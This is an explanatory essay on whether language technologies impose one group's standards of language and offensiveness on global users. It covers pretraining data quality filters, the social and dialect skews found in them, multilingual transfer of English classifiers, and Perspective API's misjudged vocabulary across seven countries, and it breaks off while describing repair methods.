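# Whose Standards Language Technology Imposes on a Global User Base

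## What does it mean to say that language technology imposes one group's standards?

Language technology is software that works with human language, such as translators, search engines, chatbots, voice assistants and programs that screen comments on news sites. The research field behind it is called natural language processing (NLP). Most of these systems learn from examples rather than hand-written rules, so their behaviour depends on which texts their makers collected and whose judgments they relied on. People almost everywhere use these systems, but their makers work in far fewer places. Critics say this arrangement spreads some people's standards to everyone else. A standard here is a rule or measure that a system uses to judge language or conduct, such as what counts as good writing or as an insult.

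Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *NLPositionality*, illustrate the criticism with two invented users, Carl from the United States and Aditya from India. Both want to use Perspective API, a toxicity classifier that scores how rude, hateful or abusive a text is. It works less well for Aditya because it can fail to flag words like "presstitute", an insult for journalists that is common in Indian online argument. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered Perspective API free since 2017, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, as Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues report in *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026). Jigsaw will shut it down after December 31, 2026, according to the company's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

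Santy and colleagues trace the difference between the two users to positionality, a social-science term for the outlook a person gets from their background and experience. A researcher born in the United States who builds a toxicity detector will probably start from American English sentences, and the finished tool will detect American insults best. Santy and colleagues call this a design bias, meaning that a system works better for some populations than for others because of choices its makers made. They write that such biases can keep systemic inequality going "by imposing one group's standards onto the rest of the world". For this they cite *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, by Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021), *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, by Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), and *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology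 Performance across the World's Languages*, by Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021).

The claim that language technology imposes one group's standards is hard to check. Santy and colleagues write that design biases "can" have this effect, but not how often they do. Later they identify the group as the West, warning that neglecting these biases "risks imposing Western standards on non-Western populations" and might amount to a new colonialism. Their paper, which won an Outstanding Paper Award at the Association for Computational Linguistics' July 2023 meeting, is mainly about measurement and doesn't define a standard or what it means to impose one. Anyone who wants to test the claim has to supply those definitions, which takes some knowledge of how these systems are built.

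### How a system is built, and where standards get in

A language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, first learns from an enormous body of writing called its pretraining corpus, and its makers have to decide what goes in. For GPT-2, an early model, OpenAI used web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. Whoever happened to be voting on Reddit therefore set a standard for what is worth reading.

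The open web is full of boilerplate, computer code, pornography and abuse, so makers then run a quality filter, a program that selects which pages enter the corpus. They train one common kind on examples of writing they consider good, often Wikipedia, books and news, and on ordinary web pages. It scores each new page by how closely it resembles the good examples. Gururangan and colleagues point out that people treat this filtering as neutral cleanup, although it rests on a value judgment about which writing is good. They call that judgment a language ideology, the sociolinguists' term for a shared, often unspoken belief about which ways of using language are better or more correct. They also argue that nobody can build a corpus without adopting some language ideology. If they are right, every system has some standard, so having one cannot in itself be grounds for complaint.

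For a task like spotting insults, makers also need labelled examples. Annotators read thousands of short texts and mark each one, guided by both the written instructions and their own standards. For Perspective, Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to drive people out of a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues found that the instructions let annotators mark a comment as toxic on either ground alone. Jigsaw did not document who the annotators were. When annotators disagree, makers often keep only the majority's answer, which leaves no record of the disagreement in the system.

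Makers then test the system on a benchmark, a set of questions with answers that somebody has declared correct. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) describes two benchmarks whose makers extended a Spanish licensing exam for doctors to several languages. They kept the Spanish physicians' answers as the correct ones in every language and consulted no physicians from other countries. This is probably harmless for questions about how a drug acts on the body, but treatment guidelines differ between countries. To judge who needs treatment for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones, American guidelines combine bone density with a risk tool of about ten variables, while German-speaking countries use a tool that includes bone density, gender, age and about fifty other variables. When guidelines lead to different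 advice, a model can be marked wrong for following the ones its users' own doctors follow.

When makers release a system, they choose its defaults, which determine what it does when the user hasn't said which language variety, country or norms apply. They also decide who may change the system and who is told about the changes. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers or a list of changes, so researchers who relied on its scores often could not tell when the standard had changed.

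One product can enter at several of these steps. Hartmann and colleagues collected 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Researchers used it to filter pretraining text in 29 of them and to evaluate language models in 61, and some datasets took its scores as training labels. Suppose the classifier gives a harmless phrase too high a toxicity score. The filter drops pages that contain the phrase, and the test later marks down a model for using it. Nobody sees a sign of the error, because the same classifier was used to filter the model's training data and to test the model.

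### Language, culture and country

Aditya could be worse off because of his language, his culture or his country. The classifier misses "presstitute" because it does not account for how people argue online in India. A shortage of Hindi or Tamil data would not explain the error, since the word combines two English words, "press" and "prostitute".

Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP*, warn against treating language and culture as interchangeable. Culture is hard to define, but Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen (2024), in *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*, offer a workable definition of it as the ideas, language and social practices that people in a society share and that arise from their interactions. Language is one part of culture and conveys other parts of it. Hershcovich and colleagues give the example that a Polish speaker can politely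 offer help with a command, while in English-speaking Anglo-Saxon cultures the same form sounds rude and people ask a question instead. A politeness detector trained on English and applied to translated Polish would therefore impose an English standard on Polish manners, even if every word were translated correctly.

Speakers of one language can belong to different cultures. Bui and colleagues imagine a medical question typed in Spanish, which might come from a doctor in Madrid, a patient in Buenos Aires or a community health worker in rural Oaxaca, Mexico. These people mostly share a language, but their health beliefs, clinical norms and access to treatment differ.

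Hershcovich and colleagues give the Nordic countries as an example of a culture that spans several languages. They cite *It's Basically the Same Language Anyway*, by Sahlgren, Olsson and colleagues (2021), an opinion piece that argues for a joint Nordic language model and asserts the cultural similarity without measuring it. Sahlgren and colleagues add that differences within the Nordic countries are probably larger than those between them, and they treat the Sámi, whose language belongs to another family, as a separate problem. So the example applies, at best, to the majority populations.

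Countries are also a poor proxy for cultures. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticises benchmarks that assign norms by nationality, with openings such as "In Chinese culture...". Drawing on anthropology, it argues that nation states are political constructions with histories of colonisation and movement across borders, and that a state does not necessarily have a single culture.

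Researchers mostly know all this but still use language and country as stand-ins. Liu and colleagues surveyed 127 publications and found that most relied on standard languages or national borders. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 375 papers, likewise found that dataset makers rely more on coarse stand-ins than on frameworks from social science. A practical reason is that every text is in some language, whereas a user's health system or religion is unknown unless someone records it. The drawback is that "one group" and "the rest of the world" nearly always mean speakers of a particular language or residents of a particular country. A result about users in India is an average over a very large number of people, many of whom would disagree about what is insulting.

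### Copied prejudice and makers' choices

Much of the public argument about bias in AI concerns prejudice that a system picks up from its data. A well-known example is a program that learned word meanings from text and completes "man is to doctor as woman is to" with "nurse". Santy and colleagues call this a social bias, meaning one that existed in society before the system copied it. They contrast it with design bias, which comes from what developers assumed when they built the system. For example, automatic captioning may fail to transcribe women's speech correctly, and it can fail this way without having learned from sexist text.

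The distinction matters for Aditya because removing prejudice from American training text would not add his missing word. Most real cases, though, probably involve both society's patterns and developers' choices. If a developer collects news stories in which the doctors are mostly men, the model copies society's pattern, but the developer picked those stories and decided to leave them unchanged. Developers' choices matter more to the question of imposed standards because somebody could have chosen differently, although any alternative would also involve choices. Santy and colleagues note that some researchers think it impossible to remove every bias from a dataset or model, because such choices are part of doing research.

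### When a standard is imposed

If every system has a standard and most have some design bias, "imposing" has to mean something narrower than either. A workable definition has three conditions:

1. The standard comes from one group.
2. Somebody applies it to people outside that group.
3. Those people had no say in it and cannot easily avoid or change it.

A rule that nearly everyone already holds does not count as one group's standard. If people in Lagos, Lima and Lyon all consider a death threat abusive, a classifier that flags death threats does not impose any one group's standard, wherever its annotators live. Showing that the makers were American is therefore not enough without evidence that other people judge differently.

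Language technology imposes a group's standards only when somebody applies them to outsiders, so tools that people build for themselves do not count. Santy and colleagues state that inclusive technology does not require every system to work for everyone, and they defend specialised resources such as MasakhaNER, a dataset for recognising names in African languages. A tool built on MasakhaNER may be useless in Finland, but Finns have no grievance because no one is using it to judge their writing.

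The condition most often left unexamined is that people have no say in a standard and no easy way to avoid it. Whether this holds can differ between people affected by the same system. News publishers, including the New York Times, built Perspective into their comment sections. A publisher could choose the score at which a comment was held back, or choose a different tool. A reader whose comment disappeared could do neither, and may never have heard of Perspective. The reader could still rephrase the comment or argue on another site, so imposition is a matter of degree, and how hard a standard must be to avoid before it counts as imposed is open to dispute. A filter that shaped a model years before its users saw it is clearly harder to avoid than a comment filter.

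Developers can impose their standards on others even when they mean to help. NLP researchers commonly hope to extend every technology to low-resource languages, which have little digital text and few datasets or tools. Drawing on the linguist Steven Bird, Hershcovich and colleagues warn that communities have their own wishes about what technology should do with their language, and that researchers who never build a relationship with those communities seriously risk imposing their own objectives.

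The three studies that Santy and colleagues cite measure quite different things. The study by Ghosh and colleagues is the closest to the example of Carl and Aditya. They took tweets from seven countries (India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines), looked for words that Perspective misjudges, and asked people in those countries how offensive the words are. Their study therefore bears on whether outsiders judge differently. It is less clear what Perspective's errors show, since Ghosh and colleagues accept that an odd score may reflect either an unwanted bias or a gap in the model's knowledge. If a classifier misses "presstitute" because the word was not in its training data, it lacks information about Indian standards, which is not obviously the same as enforcing American ones. One could reply that treating a list of American insults as complete is itself a standard,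 and the effect on Aditya is the same.

In a study limited to the United States, Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the quality filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3 and ran it on articles from high school newspapers to see which communities' writing it scores as good. This kind of evidence can tie a standard to a particular group narrower than "the West". The standard reaches people in the rest of the world only indirectly, when they use models trained on the filtered text.

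Blasi and colleagues measure how well translation, question answering and other tools perform across the world's languages. The word "imposing" fits this case most loosely, because if a language has no working tool, no one is using one to apply a standard to its speakers. Neglect becomes imposition when the lack of a tool pushes people into using English or another well-served language on terms that other people set. Performance scores alone cannot show whether that happens.

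None of the three studies set out to measure whether the people affected had any say, or any practical way around the system. The studies document misjudged vocabulary, selective filtering and an uneven spread of working tools. It is not yet clear whether these findings, together with later research on newer models and their users, show that one group's standards are imposed on everyone else.

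## Whose writing counts as good enough to train on?

Much of the text in pretraining corpora comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a small nonprofit has been building since 2008. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) put its size at more than 9.5 petabytes and called it one of the most important sources of training data since 2020, when OpenAI published GPT-3. Few developers use the archive unfiltered. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which describes GPT-3, reports that unfiltered Common Crawl text was worse than curated collections and that filtering cut it from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. The filter is six years old, but OpenAI published enough detail for outsiders to rebuild it and check whose writing gets through.

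### How GPT-3's filter scored a page

OpenAI's examples of good writing were Wikipedia, a collection of books, and WebText, the Reddit-linked pages it had used for GPT-2. Its examples of ordinary web writing were unfiltered pages from Common Crawl. It then fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that gives every word a weight. The model adds up the weights of the words on a page and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Words raise the score if they are more common in the good examples than in the ordinary ones, and lower it if they are less common.

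The GPT-3 paper calls sources such as Wikipedia "high-quality" but never defines the term, as Gururangan and colleagues point out. A score near 1 from its filter means only that a page's vocabulary resembles that of Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages, and differs from that of a random web page. The team had not sorted the ordinary pages used for comparison, so some of those were well written too.

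Pages with low scores still had a small chance of getting in. According to the paper's appendix, OpenAI kept a page if a random number, drawn from a Pareto distribution with a parameter of 9, was larger than 1 minus the page's score. The draw comes from a function in NumPy, a library for numerical computing, whose documentation explains that the numbers start at zero rather than at one, as they would in the classical version of the distribution. The probability that such a number exceeds x is (1 + x)⁻⁹. Putting in 1 minus the score for x gives a page's chance of inclusion:

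chance = (2 − score)⁻⁹

A page that scores 0 has a 0.2% chance of being included in the training data, a page that scores 0.5 has a 2.6% chance, a page that scores 0.9 has a 42% chance, and a page that scores 1 is always included. Brown and colleagues wanted mostly high-scoring pages plus a few unlike their reference texts, and they set the filter's Pareto parameter to 9 to match the spread of scores on WebText.

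OpenAI also gave the reference texts more weight in training. It trained GPT-3 on its copy of Wikipedia 3.4 times and on an enlarged WebText 2.9 times, but on less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text.

### Whose school newspapers score well

Web pages rarely record who wrote them, so it is hard to tell whose writing a filter removes. Gururangan and colleagues got around this by using American high school newspapers, because a school's address can be matched to official statistics about the people who live nearby. They collected 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 by 1,410 schools. The schools covered every state and used the same website template. Their copy of the filter, which used open substitutes for OpenAI's reference texts, distinguished reference text from ordinary web text with 92% accuracy.

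The filter learned from professional news and, as expected, scored school articles lower. Subject matter made a large difference. Among 10,000 opinion pieces scored out of 100, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" took off 5. A short first-person article about the school cafeteria would therefore score poorly for its subject, length and pronouns.

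They then averaged the scores for each school and ran a regression on 968 schools to estimate how much the average changes with one characteristic when the others stay the same. The table below applies four of the characteristics to two invented schools.

| Characteristic | Coefficient | City school | Rural school | Gap in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of county population that is rural | −0.069 | 0% | 80% | 0.055 |
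| Share of local adults with a degree | +0.059 | 60% | 20% | 0.024 |
| Median home value, per doubling | +0.010 | $800,000 | $100,000 | 0.030 |
| Number of students, per doubling | +0.006 | 2,000 | 500 | 0.012 |
| Total | | | | 0.121 |

Going from $100,000 to $800,000 takes three doublings, so home value contributes three times 0.010, and school size contributes two times 0.006. If both schools are public and have 16 students per teacher, the full regression predicts average scores of about 0.36 for the city school and 0.24 for the rural one, a gap of about 12 points.

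Under OpenAI's rule, an article at 0.36 has a 1.2% chance of inclusion and an article at 0.24 has a 0.6% chance. Both will probably be thrown out, but the city article is almost twice as likely to survive. Near the top of the scale the same gap costs more: an article at 0.95 has a 64% chance and an article at 0.83 has 24%. How much the gap matters also depends on how strict the developer is. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) reused the rule to build *The Pile*, an open corpus, but set the parameter at 3, because that gave them the amount of text they needed. With a 3, the chances for the two school articles would be 23% and 18%. (These are chances for an article at its school's average. Articles from one school vary, and because the curve is so steep near the top, a few high scorers could make up much of what gets in.)

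The effects are modest. Two schools near opposite ends of all four characteristics differ by 12 points, and a school in a county that is 14 percentage points more urban but otherwise similar scores about one point higher. The regression accounts for 14% of the variation between schools (an R² of 0.14), so most of it has other causes. The regression also omits the topics and lengths of the articles. If city students write longer articles and cover elections more often, part of the urban advantage comes from that and not from how they use English.

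It is also unclear which characteristic explains the scores, since the characteristics tend to go together. When Gururangan and colleagues added the racial make-up of each school, home value stopped being statistically significant, and neither the share of Black students nor that of Hispanic students had a significant effect. When they added the Republican share of the 2016 vote, it was strongly associated with lower scores, and neither home value nor rurality remained significant. With the other factors held equal, public schools scored 1.5 points above private ones, which doesn't fit a simple explanation based on privilege. These results also come from a single genre of writing by teenagers in one country, scored by a copy of the original filter.

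### Good writing, or familiar writing?

A filter that scores city schools' newspapers higher could be right if those newspapers were better. Gururangan and colleagues tested this indirectly by comparing the filter's scores with three judgments that people make about text.

To test for factual accuracy, they scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and about 7,700 from outlets rated unreliable. The scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. For essay writing, they used 12,100 answers to the TOEFL, an exam in English as a foreign language. The examiners' marks correlated only weakly with the filter's scores (0.12), but the exam question had a large effect. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored some 70 points higher than essays on whether to travel in a group, a question that tends to draw out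 personal experience. For literary merit, they used books that had won a Pulitzer Prize. Prize-winning poetry and drama scored lower than prize-winning non-fiction and novels, and lower than a collection of self-published fiction.

These results weaken the defence that the filter simply finds better writing, which happens to come from richer places. The filter selects text that shares the subjects and genres of its reference collection. The results don't show that OpenAI made a false claim about the filter, because the company never said that it measured truth or literary merit. Gururangan and colleagues add that examiners and prize juries have their own language ideologies, noting that white authors have won 84% of Pulitzers since 1918.

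"Whose Language Counts as High Quality?" mainly concludes that GPT-3's quality filter reinforces an ideology in which writing by people from wealthy, urban and educated backgrounds is worth more. OpenAI's staff need not have believed this. They presumably thought that encyclopedias, books and popular links were good examples of text, and the social slant follows from who writes such things. In an open copy of WebText, 1% of the websites supply 75% of the documents, and the biggest suppliers are the BBC, the Guardian, the Washington Post and the New York Times. The standard seems to be that of professional English-language writers, mostly British and American, rather than that of "the West", so a student in rural Kansas is as much an outsider as many people abroad.

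### Beyond school newspapers

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, tested filters on the wider web. They gathered 10.3 million English-language websites that have an "about" page, and used programs to extract what the owners said about their interests, jobs and locations. They ran ten filters on another page from each site. Five scored how closely the page resembled a reference collection, one applied hand-written rules about things like length and repetition, and four were language identifiers, programs that decide whether a page is in English. All ten had appeared in published work. Lucy and colleagues note that the documentation for the best-known commercial models often lacks the detail needed to reproduce their filtering.

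Four of the filters used the same ordinary pages for comparison but different examples of good writing, and different websites scored highly under each. News and software sites scored well when the good examples were pages linked from Reddit, while research, film, music and art sites scored well when they came from Wikipedia. This is fairly direct evidence that the standard comes from the collection the developer picked. When the good examples came from GPT-3's mixture of sources, keeping only the top-scoring tenth of all pages would retain 38% of those by people who call themselves correspondents, and removing only the bottom tenth would delete 33% of those by home inspectors.

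Removing home inspectors' websites hardly seems unjust, since they are largely advertising, but a model that learns from fewer of them may be worse at answering questions about damp or roofing. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations also scored slightly lower on all five of the resemblance filters. However, individuals scored higher than organisations under every filter, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organisations have professional editors. A country's wealth had no significant relationship with its scores.

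Location mattered most for the language identifiers. One of them was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked to East Asia as one linked to Northern Europe. Subject matter explains part of the gap, since 29% of the East Asian sites were in a low-scoring cluster of industrial equipment pages, but Asian sites still scored lowest when Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic. Some pages mixed English with Chinese or another language, and some were in English but full of Asian names, which the programs misclassified as foreign text. If a shop in Taipei puts English and Chinese descriptions on one page, the filter can remove both. The developers of these pipelines had assumed that a page has one language, which is a poor assumption for much of Asia.

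*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on dialect. It examines 12 open corpora for African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans speak, with features such as a "be" that marks habitual action ("he be driving"). An automatic classifier labelled 0.18% of pages as African American Language in a lightly filtered corpus. In FineWeb-Edu, which is limited to pages that a program rates as educational, it labelled 0.0009%, or about nine pages in a million.

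C4, a widely used corpus, leaves out every page that contains a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. A second version exists without that step, so comparing the two isolates the filter's effect. According to Deas and colleagues, the list removes about 8% of all pages and 37% of those in African American Language.

They also ran 16 automatic filters on equal numbers of pages in African American Language and in what they call White Mainstream English. Some of these filters score toxicity rather than quality. Thirteen gave the African American Language pages lower scores. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia among their examples of good text, so the original complaint, that filters favor writing that resembles Wikipedia, can't fully explain the results.

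A weakness in this experiment makes the 13 out of 16 hard to interpret. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers to check pages from C4. Among the pages that the classifier had rated at least 90% likely to be African American Language, they found features of it in only 23%. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The filter experiment used the same classifier with a lower cut-off of 80%. If its pages were similar, many of the low scores went to junk that any sensible filter would drop. The African American Language pages were also about a third shorter on average, and Lucy and colleagues found that nearly all model-based filters give shorter pages lower scores.

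The scarcity itself is easier to believe, because removing the false matches would lower the counts further, although the classifier learned from tweets and may also miss real examples in longer texts. Deas and colleagues suspect that the scarcity has more to do with the choice of sources than with the filtering. Most of the 16 filters scored transcripts of everyday African American conversation above tweets and song lyrics, but such transcripts are rare online. Annotators judged that 51% of the C4 texts in which they did find features of the variety were unlikely to be by native speakers, and adding more text like this would not benefit African Americans. Some of it came from companies' social media accounts.

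### From Wikipedia to "educational value"

Developers have since moved on from selecting text by its resemblance to Wikipedia. For FineWeb-Edu, researchers had a language model grade web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a small classifier to predict the grades. A rival corpus, DCLM, uses a classifier to select text resembling instructions and answers. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) note in *Nemotron-CC* that both projects made large gains on benchmarks by discarding 90% of their data.

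These classifiers learned from English. For other languages, developers used to look for a local model of good writing. Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019), in *CCNet*, trained a separate model on the Wikipedia of each of 48 languages and ranked pages by how well that model predicted them, so a Turkish page had to resemble Turkish Wikipedia. Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, instead carry the English judgment over to more than 100 languages. Their method has three steps:

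1. They translate about five million web pages from 100 languages into English, and tell the translation model to preserve the style and even the mistakes.
2. They score the translations with the English classifiers from FineWeb-Edu and DCLM.
3. They train a small neural network to predict those scores from the original, untranslated pages.

The network can then grade a page without translating it. Sabolčec and colleagues report that it reproduces the English classifier's criteria even in languages absent from its training data. They present this as a success, and for languages with no labelled data it is an easy way to get a filter at all. It is also a very literal case of applying a standard made in one language to the rest.

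Two of their choices reduced the influence of the English criteria. They started from real non-English pages, which kept the topics and conventions of each language's web in the training data. They also kept the top 10% of pages within each language, so no language lost its share to English. But the English criteria still determined which Turkish or Basque pages represented those languages.

Sabolčec and colleagues conclude that their adaptation doesn't in itself introduce cultural bias, provided the English classifier and the underlying language representations are unbiased, but that is a large assumption. They call the FineWeb-Edu grading prompt culture-neutral but don't test whether the grades are. On CulturalBench, a test of knowledge about different countries, a model trained on their selection scored 61.6%, against 61.4% for a model trained on the output of a filter built from multilingual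 examples. A version of their classifier that had learned from English pages alone led to a lower score, 59.3%. Without a model trained on unfiltered data, the comparison can show that translating an English standard does no worse than the multilingual filter, but not whether filtering reduces cultural knowledge.

On INCLUDE, a benchmark that draws on local exams from many countries, models trained on text chosen by the educational filter scored slightly higher at every model size than models trained on text without model-based filtering. The smallest models scored 29.1% against 28.2%, and the largest 38.2% against 38.0%. These results give no sign that filtering damages the kind of regional knowledge that exams cover.

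Other teams have had mixed results with imported criteria. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) reports that in German, FineWeb-Edu-style filtering did no better than leaving the data unfiltered, while DCLM-style filtering helped. Strict filters can also leave too little text in some languages. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), keeping the top 10% of Arabic pages left so few that the researchers had to repeat the data ten times, while most other text appeared at most twice.

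*MoganBert-TR* (2026), a report on a Turkish model, gives a small example of what local knowledge adds. Its developers had a language model grade Turkish pages and planned to keep those graded 3 or higher. When they checked what they were discarding, they found that most pages graded 2 were genuine news, recipes and stock-market reports. Apparent signs of gambling content, such as "bet", were mostly false alarms from words like "betondan", meaning "from concrete". They lowered the threshold to 2, a change that only someone who reads Turkish would have seen was needed.

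### Do better benchmark scores settle the matter?

Developers can reply with evidence that filters make better models. Brown and colleagues found that their filter improved predictions on several kinds of text outside the training data. Sabolčec and colleagues cite work in which training on selected pages reached the same benchmark scores with as little as a tenth of the text. Using less text saves a great deal of money, and users everywhere gain from cheaper and more capable models, including users whose own writing would have failed the filter.

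Whose writing counts as good enough depends on what the benchmarks test. Deas and colleagues observe that popular benchmarks draw on academic exams and video captions, which contain hardly any African American Language. A developer who tunes a data filter to these benchmarks therefore has no reason to keep text written in it.

In the smallest models trained by Sabolčec and colleagues, the educational filter raised average accuracy over nine tests from 38.5% to 41.4%, and three science tests supplied about three quarters of that gain. Accuracy rose by 10.2 points on ARC, a set of school science questions. It rose by 5.6 points on OpenBookQA, which also covers elementary science, and by 3.5 on a translated version of ARC. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, the gain was 0.4 points. In the largest models, which used filtered text only in the last stretch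 of training, the average gain was 0.3 points.

A filter that selects educational pages helps mainly with school questions. School science is worth having in a model, but the average score would look different if the nine tests had included more everyday conversation or local news. At least in this experiment, the benchmarks favour the same kind of text as the filter, so they are weak evidence that the discarded text was worthless.

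Stricter quality filtering doesn't always improve a model's performance, even on ordinary benchmarks. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) used a GPT-3-style filter at six different strengths to select training text for models of the same size. Aggressive filtering made performance worse, and a shortage of data can't explain the drop because each model was trained on 40 gigabytes of text.

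*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) confirms that classifier-based filters raise benchmark scores, but not because the surviving pages resemble the reference collection. Some models trained on filtered web pages even beat models trained on the reference texts themselves. Much of the benefit seems to come from removing the worst pages. If so, developers could perhaps keep most of the gain and give up most of the preference for encyclopedic prose, though somebody would have to build such a filter and test it. The paper's experiments also show that training on text the filter rates highly does not speed up learning on text it rates poorly. This counts against the idea that a better model overall will also be better at handling the kinds of writing the filter removed.

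Benchmarks for cultural knowledge could in principle catch what school questions miss. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) measured their coverage by labelling 277 cultural benchmarks and 30.9 billion web pages by language, region and cultural topic. The pages came from the collections that FineWeb-Edu and Sabolčec and colleagues select from. All 266 combinations of topic and world region had at least 50 pages, but 56 of them (21%) had no benchmark. The Caribbean lacked one for 11 of the 14 topics. Bosnian in Bosnia and Herzegovina has 3 million pages but no region-specific benchmark. A filter could delete much of that text without lowering any score that developers look at.

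These labels are rough. Al Ghussin and colleagues used web addresses to assign pages to regions, which worked for only 26% of the pages. Two people who sorted topics into cultural categories agreed only slightly more often than chance, and the automatic labels matched their consensus 22% of the time. The team then scrambled the labels 1,000 times to mimic that error rate, and the counts of covered and uncovered combinations held up every time. But fifty pages is a low threshold for a collection of 30.9 billion.

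Al Ghussin and colleagues also found that English pages from India cover a different mix of topics from American ones, and the difference is far larger than noise in their method would produce. Sabolčec and colleagues select the top tenth of pages in each language, so Bosnian pages don't compete with English ones. But Indian pages in English still compete with American ones for the same places, under a score that began as a judgment about English text. Al Ghussin and colleagues counted pages before any such selection, so their figures can't show how many of the Indian pages would be selected.

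## Whose idea of offensive language do toxicity detectors apply?

A toxicity detector acts on a comment almost as soon as somebody posts it. In 2021, Perspective API gave "You are a Tamilian!" a toxicity score of 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 and "You are a Californian!" a score of 0.17, though both sentences only say where somebody comes from. "Madarchod, let it go!", which contains a coarse Hindi insult, scored 0.10, while the same sentence with the English equivalent scored 0.97. A website that held back every comment scoring above 0.7 would have blocked "You are a Tamilian!" and published the Hindi insult.

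These scores come from Ghosh and colleagues. Most earlier tests of such tools began with a list of words for groups chosen in advance, such as gay or disabled people, so they could only find errors that researchers had anticipated. Few of the lists covered anything outside the West. Ghosh and colleagues wanted a method that would find the words automatically. Three of the four team members had Google email addresses, so the study was partly Google examining its own product.

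### Finding the words a detector misjudges

The team sorted 73 million tweets, posted in the seven countries in 2018 and 2019, by whether Perspective rated them toxic. For each country, they compared how often each word appeared in toxic tweets and in the rest, correcting for very rare words that could seem important by chance. Common swear words ranked highest in every country, so the team kept only words that were unusually frequent in one country's toxic tweets compared with the other countries'. The resulting lists ranged from 260 words for Jamaica to 666 for India.

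A word can appear on this list even if Perspective doesn't recognise it. "Madarchod" is on India's list, presumably because people who use it tend to put other insults in the same tweet. A slur that appears mostly in otherwise polite tweets would probably not make the list.

To see what each word does on its own, the team put it in place of "person" in 33 template sentences. The templates range from "The person is there", which scores 0.05, through "I really dislike person" (0.45) to "Person sucks" (0.89). Each word therefore gets 33 new scores, and a standard clustering algorithm puts words with similar sets of scores together. The team settled on four clusters after inspecting the results for different numbers. For India they look roughly like this:

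| Effect on the template scores | Examples | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all become very high | morons, bastards, scum | Insults that Perspective knows |
| They rise, most of all in the middle of the range | muslim, feminist, pakistani | Harmless words that Perspective penalises |
| Mild sentences rise, hostile ones hardly change | presstitute, kutta ("dog") | Insults that Perspective half knows |
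| Hardly any change | journalist, wife, congi (an insult for supporters of the Congress Party) | Harmless words, mixed with insults that Perspective doesn't know |

Ghosh and colleagues interpret the clusters along two axes. The descriptive axis is whether the word itself causes the higher score or merely appears alongside words that do. The prescriptive axis is whether the word should raise the score. Researchers can use the templates to answer the descriptive question, but the prescriptive answer depends on somebody's standard, so they can't settle it by collecting more tweets.

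A toxicity detector can block harmless comments because a word like "Hindus" raises the score, and it can let abuse through because an insult like "madarchod" doesn't. These errors often harm different people, since a missed insult harms its target and a false alarm harms the person who wrote the comment. For example, one tweet in the study was a prayer asking Allah to have mercy on suffering Muslims. It scored 0.67, and replacing "muslims" with "people" lowered the score to 0.36.

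The paper classifies "indian" inconsistently. It gives the word as an example of one that merely appears alongside toxic language, but its clusters place it among the words that raise the score. The study measured scores, not removals. Whether a real comment was removed depended on the threshold the website had chosen and on whether a moderator looked at it.

### What people in those countries thought

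To check the prescriptive side, the team recruited 25 raters in each country except Jamaica, where it failed to recruit any, so nobody has checked the Jamaican words. Each rater sorted 60 words into inoffensive, sometimes offensive, highly offensive or unknown. Ten of the 60 were control words, and the team excluded anyone who got more than three of those wrong. In each country with raters, 250 words received five ratings each. The team cautions that its Indian raters probably over-represent the middle class, upper castes and the few states with technology hubs.

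The researchers expected raters to find the words that Perspective seemed to penalise wrongly about as harmless as the words it ignored. In India, ratings of the two clusters did not differ statistically, as expected. In Nigeria, raters found the first cluster more offensive than the second, and even slightly more offensive than the half-recognised insults. The first cluster contained "feminist", "africans", "junkie" and "maggot", which the researchers had considered only mildly negative.

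Ghosh and colleagues take this as a reason to ask people in a country before deciding that a detector's score is wrong. That seems right, but the result is averaged over a cluster, so we can't tell whether Nigerian raters objected to "feminist" or only to words like "maggot". If they did object to "feminist", an outside researcher who lowered its score would also be imposing a standard, perhaps a better one, on Nigerians.

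### Trying to repair the errors

The team had no access to Perspective's training data, so they trained a small language model, DistilBERT, on comments that Jigsaw had released for a public competition. Their method then flagged 150 suspicious words, and they worked on the 120 that appeared at least ten times in toxic comments and ten times in harmless ones. They tried three repairs:

- **Deletion** drops every training comment that contains one of the words.
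- **Substitution** keeps the comments but replaces the words with a blank marker.
- **Balancing** adds a round of training in which each word appears in equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments.

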